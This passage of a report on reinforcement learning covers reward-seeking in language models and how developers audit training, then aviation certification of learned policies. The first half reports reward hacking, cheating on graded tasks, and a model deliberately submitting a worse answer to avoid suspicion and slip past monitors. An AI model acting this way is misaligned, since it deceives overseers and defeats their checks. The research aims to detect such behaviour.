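The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and that version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it was trained to please.

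These results come from a single training run, and users never received those checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Such training evidently does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking.

### Why a trait can spread without a reward of its own

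The o3 checkpoints came to pay attention to the grader, although no one rewarded that attention directly. Redwood Research explains such changes as a form of selection. If picking up rubbish earns reward, training strengthens whatever part of the network makes that action more likely. That can include a general tendency to favour actions the model predicts will earn reward, which training strengthens whenever the prediction is right.

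Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this process. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/(average w).

Here z is 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if not, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

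Suppose half of a model's answers pass a test. An update multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.1 and that of each failing answer by 0.9, so the average w is 1. If 30% of the passing answers mention the grader but only 10% of the failing ones do, the trait starts at 20%. The covariance is

0.5 × 1.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.01,

so the trait rises to 21% after one update, although the test never examined it. If the trait were equally common in both groups, it would not change. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they observed while training language models.

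Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause.

Variety in the training environments may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took, and the threshold was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

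Using more training environments can limit how much training reinforces a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 updates equally among 10 environments. At most 100 updates can reinforce the trick, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. With 100 environments, the maximum for the trick falls to 10, but the maximum for the general strategy is still 1,000.

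This complicates the remedy of more varied testing, which Thompson proposed for evolved circuits and Sakana AI adopted for GPU kernels. Varied tests remove tricks that depend on one setting, but they do not remove a model's habit of working out what each new grader rewards, and may even encourage it.

### Auditing the training environments

Developers can look for problems in the training tasks, in the model's behaviour during training, or in the finished model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effect of bad tasks by training a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The model learned to cheat, and also cheated on other graded tasks. On tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version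 and refused harmful requests. But it could be led to carry out the same requests when the prompt said the task would be graded and a grader was visible in its environment.

An audit that tested this model only in ordinary conversation would have missed the damage. Auditors therefore need to give a model the same request with and without a visible grader.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour at successive steps of training, and uses the results to decide whether to continue or change a run. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.8, note that a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected awareness of the grader, though not necessarily cheating, in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

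Reading a model's written reasoning can miss actions aimed at the grader. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any mention of the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that flags only implausibly high scores would have missed this.

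Penalising the cheating that an audit finds may not stop it. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. A penalty applies only to the cheating that the grader detects, so undetected cheating is still rewarded.

Rewarding good conduct directly may help. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception and reward hacking. It also resisted later attempts to train it towards harmful behaviour. These results are encouraging, but a model that had become better at recognising what benchmarks reward would also score higher on many of them.

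Outside auditors have begun to examine training. Six people from Apollo Research are carrying out a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. The plan gives them access to selected checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

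In early December 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research disagreed publicly about how much of the training Apollo could examine. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that this misrepresented the initial access, that the access covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. The scope matters because a fault in one set of environments can shape a model even if the rest are sound.

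### Behaviour outside training

Suppose auditors examine 300 environments, chosen at random from 100,000, and find no fault. They can say with 95% confidence, by the binomial bound, that fewer than about 1% are faulty. Almost 1,000 environments could still be faulty, and training rewards the model for any exploit it finds in them.

Even perfect graders would not determine how the model behaves outside training. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An audit of the reward would have found nothing wrong, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. A tester had to move the coin to reveal the mistake.

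The equivalent test for a reward-seeking model is to change or remove the grader, but this is harder because the model may recognise the test. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has published automated misalignment scores that fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that the trend is harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of evaluations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

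A model that knows it is being tested does not always behave better in the test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they did not give the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

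## What aviation regulators ask of reinforcement learning and of optimisers used as tools

An authority must approve flight software before passengers depend on it, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot refuse the terms of examination as a language model's developer can with outside auditors. In Europe, that authority is usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). By late 2026, EASA had proposed rules for some kinds of machine learning, but not yet for reinforcement learning. Engineers who use an optimiser only to produce a design have an easier route to approval, because EASA may accept thorough checks of the design instead of checks of the optimiser.

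### Tracing code to requirements

Approval of ordinary flight software depends on traceability. Developers must connect the software's behaviour to written requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft flies faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet. A programmer writes

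if speed > 250 and altitude < 10,000: show warning.

A reviewer can trace this line of code back to the requirement and forward to tests at, for example, 249 and 251 knots. The reviewer also looks for lines that trace to no requirement, because they may introduce unintended behaviour.

The policy that turned the InnoCube satellite has more than 10,000 weights, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not spin faster than 20° per second". The code that multiplies the inputs by the weights is short and easy to trace, but the same code would run any other policy of that size, including a dangerous one.

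Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have a joint committee on this problem. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast conventional software, which people design so that others can understand and audit it, with learned models, whose detailed design comes from a machine and has no direct link to the functions the aircraft needs. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority likewise considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. Its *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, a set of extra requirements for designs with features the ordinary rules did not foresee.

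ACAS X largely avoided the difficulty, because manufacturers can trace their equipment to the decision logic in its standard.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for traceability. *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (Aviation Today, 2021) quoted the agency's definition when the agency published its first guidance. Under that definition, assurance is based on evidence about the data, the learning process and the model's performance on new inputs, rather than about the code.

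The developer first describes where the system will work. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) lists three central definitions: a concept of operations, an operational domain for the system, and an operational design domain for its learned component. For a collision-avoidance network, the operational design domain might specify one intruder aircraft within 10 nautical miles, closing at no more than 1,000 knots. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives such a domain step by step for a collision-avoidance system.

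The domain gives reviewers something to check the data against. In EASA's Issue 02, the 2024 version of its guidance, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes requirements for the learned component and its data.
2. The developer collects and prepares the data, and checks that they are accurate and cover the domain.
3. The developer trains a model and verifies it on data kept apart from training.
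4. The developer converts the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verifies it again in case the conversion has changed its behaviour.
5. The developer checks the finished component against the original requirements.

This suits a classifier, whose data stay the same while it trains, but a reinforcement learner's data change with its policy. If an early policy crashes a simulated drone within 20 seconds, the records from that policy lack the states a later one reaches by keeping the drone in the air for another ten minutes. Reviewers therefore can't establish with a single check that the data are complete.

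A faulty reward can also affect every decision the policy makes, whereas a few wrong labels in a large dataset may do little harm. Learning assurance for a policy would therefore need to cover the simulator, starting conditions and reward, much as AMLAS-RL does.

### What EASA's documents cover

EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much they leave to people. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

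- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 systems assist a person who makes the decision.
- Level 2 systems decide or act automatically while a person oversees them.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

A program that suggests a turn to an air traffic controller is at Level 1. It is at Level 2 if it sends the instruction directly to the aircraft and the controller can cancel that instruction.

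Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. It describes what the agency is likely to expect from developers, but it is not law. EASA is now writing binding aviation rules in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on August 1, 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law.

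EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, bases it on Issue 02. The proposal therefore covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on September 10 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

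On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not specify what a developer must show about a reward, a simulator or a policy. The consultation closed on August 12, and EASA still described the document as a proposed issue in its September conference paper.

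| Document | Date | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Not covered | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | To be added later | Proposed rules |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Covered | Draft guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Planned for December 31, 2026 | Left to the second issue | Draft industry standard |

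A company that wants to fly a learned policy can read EASA's draft guidance to see what the agency is considering, but there is no settled European rule to design to yet.

### The industry standard and the American approach

Regulators rarely write detailed engineering methods themselves. They usually accept an industry standard as one way to comply with their rules, as the FAA and EASA did with the software standard DO-178C. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing together since 2019.

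According to the committee's slides of August 2025, the standard's first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before use. Aviation grades airborne software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it if the safety analysis calls for level A or B.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of December 31, 2026. The page also lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on June 30, 2027. The second issue of the standard is to cover reinforcement learning.

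Q-learning involves chance during training, but the frozen gearbox table it produces always gives the same action in the same state. EUROCAE's page describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, a common objection to certifying them, but that description does not separate the optimiser from its product. In this respect, the committee's slides treat a deployed model like ordinary software, as either correct and qualified or not.

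In the United States, the FAA has no general AI law to implement and has worked mainly within its existing rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to rely on industry standards where it can. Both regulators therefore rely on the same standards committee, and a delay in its work on reinforcement learning affects both.

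In a 2025 survey of practitioners, however, ten of the 41 respondents (24%) said their system had gone through certification. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, and we cannot tell from the percentage which authorities accepted the systems or how strict their rules were.

### A proposal for certifying policies

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have suggested what specific requirements for reinforcement learning might look like. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) assigns each application to one of four levels, based on how critical the task is for safety and how much authority the policy has. Level A covers applications whose failure could kill many people. At Level D, a failure only reduces safety margins, and a human operator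 can make up for it.

The applicant then provides evidence on six subjects. The requirements are cumulative, so an application at Level A must also meet those for Levels B, C and D. Ribeiro and colleagues use "agent" to mean the aircraft or other thing that the policy controls.

| Subject | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of success in expected operation | Examples that represent the whole range of operation | For a table, analysis of every state and action; for a neural network, use only in tested combinations | Same as B |
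| Environment | Declaration that training was a fair representation | Proof of good similarity | Main uncertainties identified and tested | Real environment or high-fidelity simulator; all ranges of uncertainty tested |
| Agent | Declaration that the training model was fair | Examples that support this | Highly faithful model; detection of unexpected performance | Training with real data from the agent; limits on control if it performs unexpectedly |
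| Actions | No forbidden action in the commonest states | Analysis of sequences of actions as well | No temporary "bad" states | Safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | A fair number of tests | Extensive tests of expected operation | Safeguards against rare events | Worst-case tests; prediction of future hazards |
| Retraining | Declaration that existing functions still work | Extensive new tests | New certification, unless added training leaves existing behaviour unchanged | New certification after any change |

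### Applying the levels to an air traffic controller

Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a policy that outputs instructions for aircraft to turn, climb or descend. The policy trains in a simulator of airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. Its inputs include the bearings, distances and vertical separations between aircraft, how far an aircraft has strayed from its route, and the time since the last instruction.

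If the policy sends instructions without a controller's approval, it belongs at Level A because a mistake could cause a mid-air collision. If a controller approves each instruction, a lower level may be justified, but only if the controller would notice a bad one in time. EASA warns that just having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that the applicant choose the higher level when in doubt.

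The evidence on the algorithm is already hard to produce because, under Level A, the policy may act only in combinations of states and actions that someone has tested. The inputs vary continuously, so no table can hold every state. Suppose the state consists of three numbers for each of three nearby aircraft, plus two numbers for the route and the last instruction. Dividing the range of each of these eleven numbers into 20 parts gives 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion, combinations. Testing each combination once would take about six and a half years at a million tests per second.

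Level B also has a stricter requirement for the environment, a full analysis of all states and actions, which Ribeiro and colleagues consider impossible for neural networks. Their proposal, read literally, would therefore exclude every neural network from Levels A and B. They probably intended the restriction to tested combinations as the alternative to this analysis, but the wording would need to change before a regulator could use it.

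The evidence on the environment is stronger. The simulator predicts flight paths with a probabilistic model based on more than 20 million real flights. The model should represent ordinary traffic well, but a situation that arises once in 100 million flights has about an 82% chance of being absent from 20 million. Human controllers also managed the recorded flights, so the learned policy could create situations that controllers usually prevent and that the records rarely include. A sepsis policy that departs from doctors' decisions can have the same problem.

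For the agent, the applicant would compare simulated aircraft with real ones, including how long their pilots take to respond. A safeguard would have to notice when an aircraft fails to turn as instructed, because the policy would otherwise continue as if it had. The evidence on actions must also cover sequences, because the policy might send one aircraft down through another's altitude and plan to turn it away a minute later. That plan depends on the second instruction arriving, and the radio may be busy. From Level B upwards, the proposal rules out such temporary bad states. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding these states during training also restricts exploration and may make the policy less efficient.

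A search for likely failures, such as the adaptive stress testing used on ACAS X, could provide evidence on hazards. At Level A, the system must also predict dangerous situations while it is running and recognise states outside the tested range.

If the authorities redrew a sector of the airspace, the policy might need more training, and at Level A any change requires a new certification. Level B makes an exception for training that leaves existing behaviour unchanged, but that is hard to show for a neural network because the same weights affect its behaviour in old and new situations.

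The most important omission is the reward. None of the six sets of requirements mentions it, whereas AMLAS-RL has developers record it. The air traffic policy earns reward for keeping aircraft on their routes and apart from each other, and for avoiding unnecessary instructions. Suppose that a turn loses the policy 4 points of reward, and that each nautical mile short of the required 5-mile separation loses it 6. If two aircraft are going to pass 4.5 miles apart, doing nothing loses 3 points, so the policy lets them pass too close. It intervenes only if they would pass within about 4.3 miles.

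Tests of the policy's actions might reveal this, provided they include such near misses, but a reviewer who saw the reward could find it with one division. Ribeiro and colleagues present their framework as a first version and plan to try it on applications that are close to completion. Those trials would be a good opportunity to add the reward to the framework.

### Optimisers used as tools

When an evolutionary algorithm designs a bracket, only the bracket flies, so engineers can certify it like any other bracket. They still need to establish how far they rely on the software that designed it.

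Aviation deals with optimisers used as tools through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the way engineers use it. In its conference paper, EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Under this proposal, if they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. DO-178C already has a similar rule for conventional software tools. It also distinguishes tools that could put an error into the flight software from tools that could only fail to detect one, and is generally stricter about the first kind.

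The earlier cases show why the words "fully" and "independently" matter in EASA's test. The engineers behind the ST5 antenna would probably not have had to qualify their evolutionary algorithm, because independent measurements covered nearly all of the mission's requirements. GenProg's patches would fail both conditions, because the tests were incomplete and the search had already used them.

If engineers rely on a proof instead, as with the evolved spacecraft controllers, they would need to qualify the proof checker. The checker is a better candidate for qualification than the search because it is much smaller and has an exact definition of a correct result.

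Qualifying the optimiser would be harder, because the developer would have to state what the search must achieve and show that it does so. Good designs would not be enough evidence, since a genetic algorithm with a serious bug can still return them. For most design work, verifying the design takes less effort.

Checking a search tool's output can't replace qualifying the tool when the safety claim depends on the search having found the best or worst case. Suppose engineers use a genetic algorithm to look for the gust that bends a wing most, and it reports a load of 1.8 units. They can confirm that figure by simulating the gust again, but another gust might still produce 2.0. If they build the wing for 1.8 plus a margin, they are relying on the search, so they must either qualify it or calculate an upper limit on the load by another method. The same applies to STARLA and other searches for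 failures if testers do less testing because a search found none.

Reinforcement learning can use the tool route if its product is simple enough to verify completely. The frozen gearbox table meets this condition for rules about single shifts. A complete check of the air traffic policy is impractical, so the way it was trained remains part of the evidence.

Standards for AI tools are also at an early stage. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, refers to ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

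### Whether an optimiser counts as AI

EASA's test refers to AI-based tools, so whether it applies to an evolutionary algorithm depends on whether the algorithm counts as AI. EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, define AI as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. This definition closely follows the AI Act's. The slides list reinforcement learning as a kind of machine learning. An evolutionary search for a light bracket could also fit the definition, since it has an objective and works out a design.

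The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of AI leave it unclear whether the Act covers a standard genetic algorithm. They exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up well-established optimisation methods, on the grounds that such systems do not go beyond basic data processing. But they also list search and optimisation methods among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that can count as AI.

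Whether a genetic algorithm counts as ordinary software may make little practical difference in aircraft design. Under DO-178C, a conventional tool also needs qualification if engineers rely on its output without verifying it, so they would still need to check the wing load the algorithm outputs.
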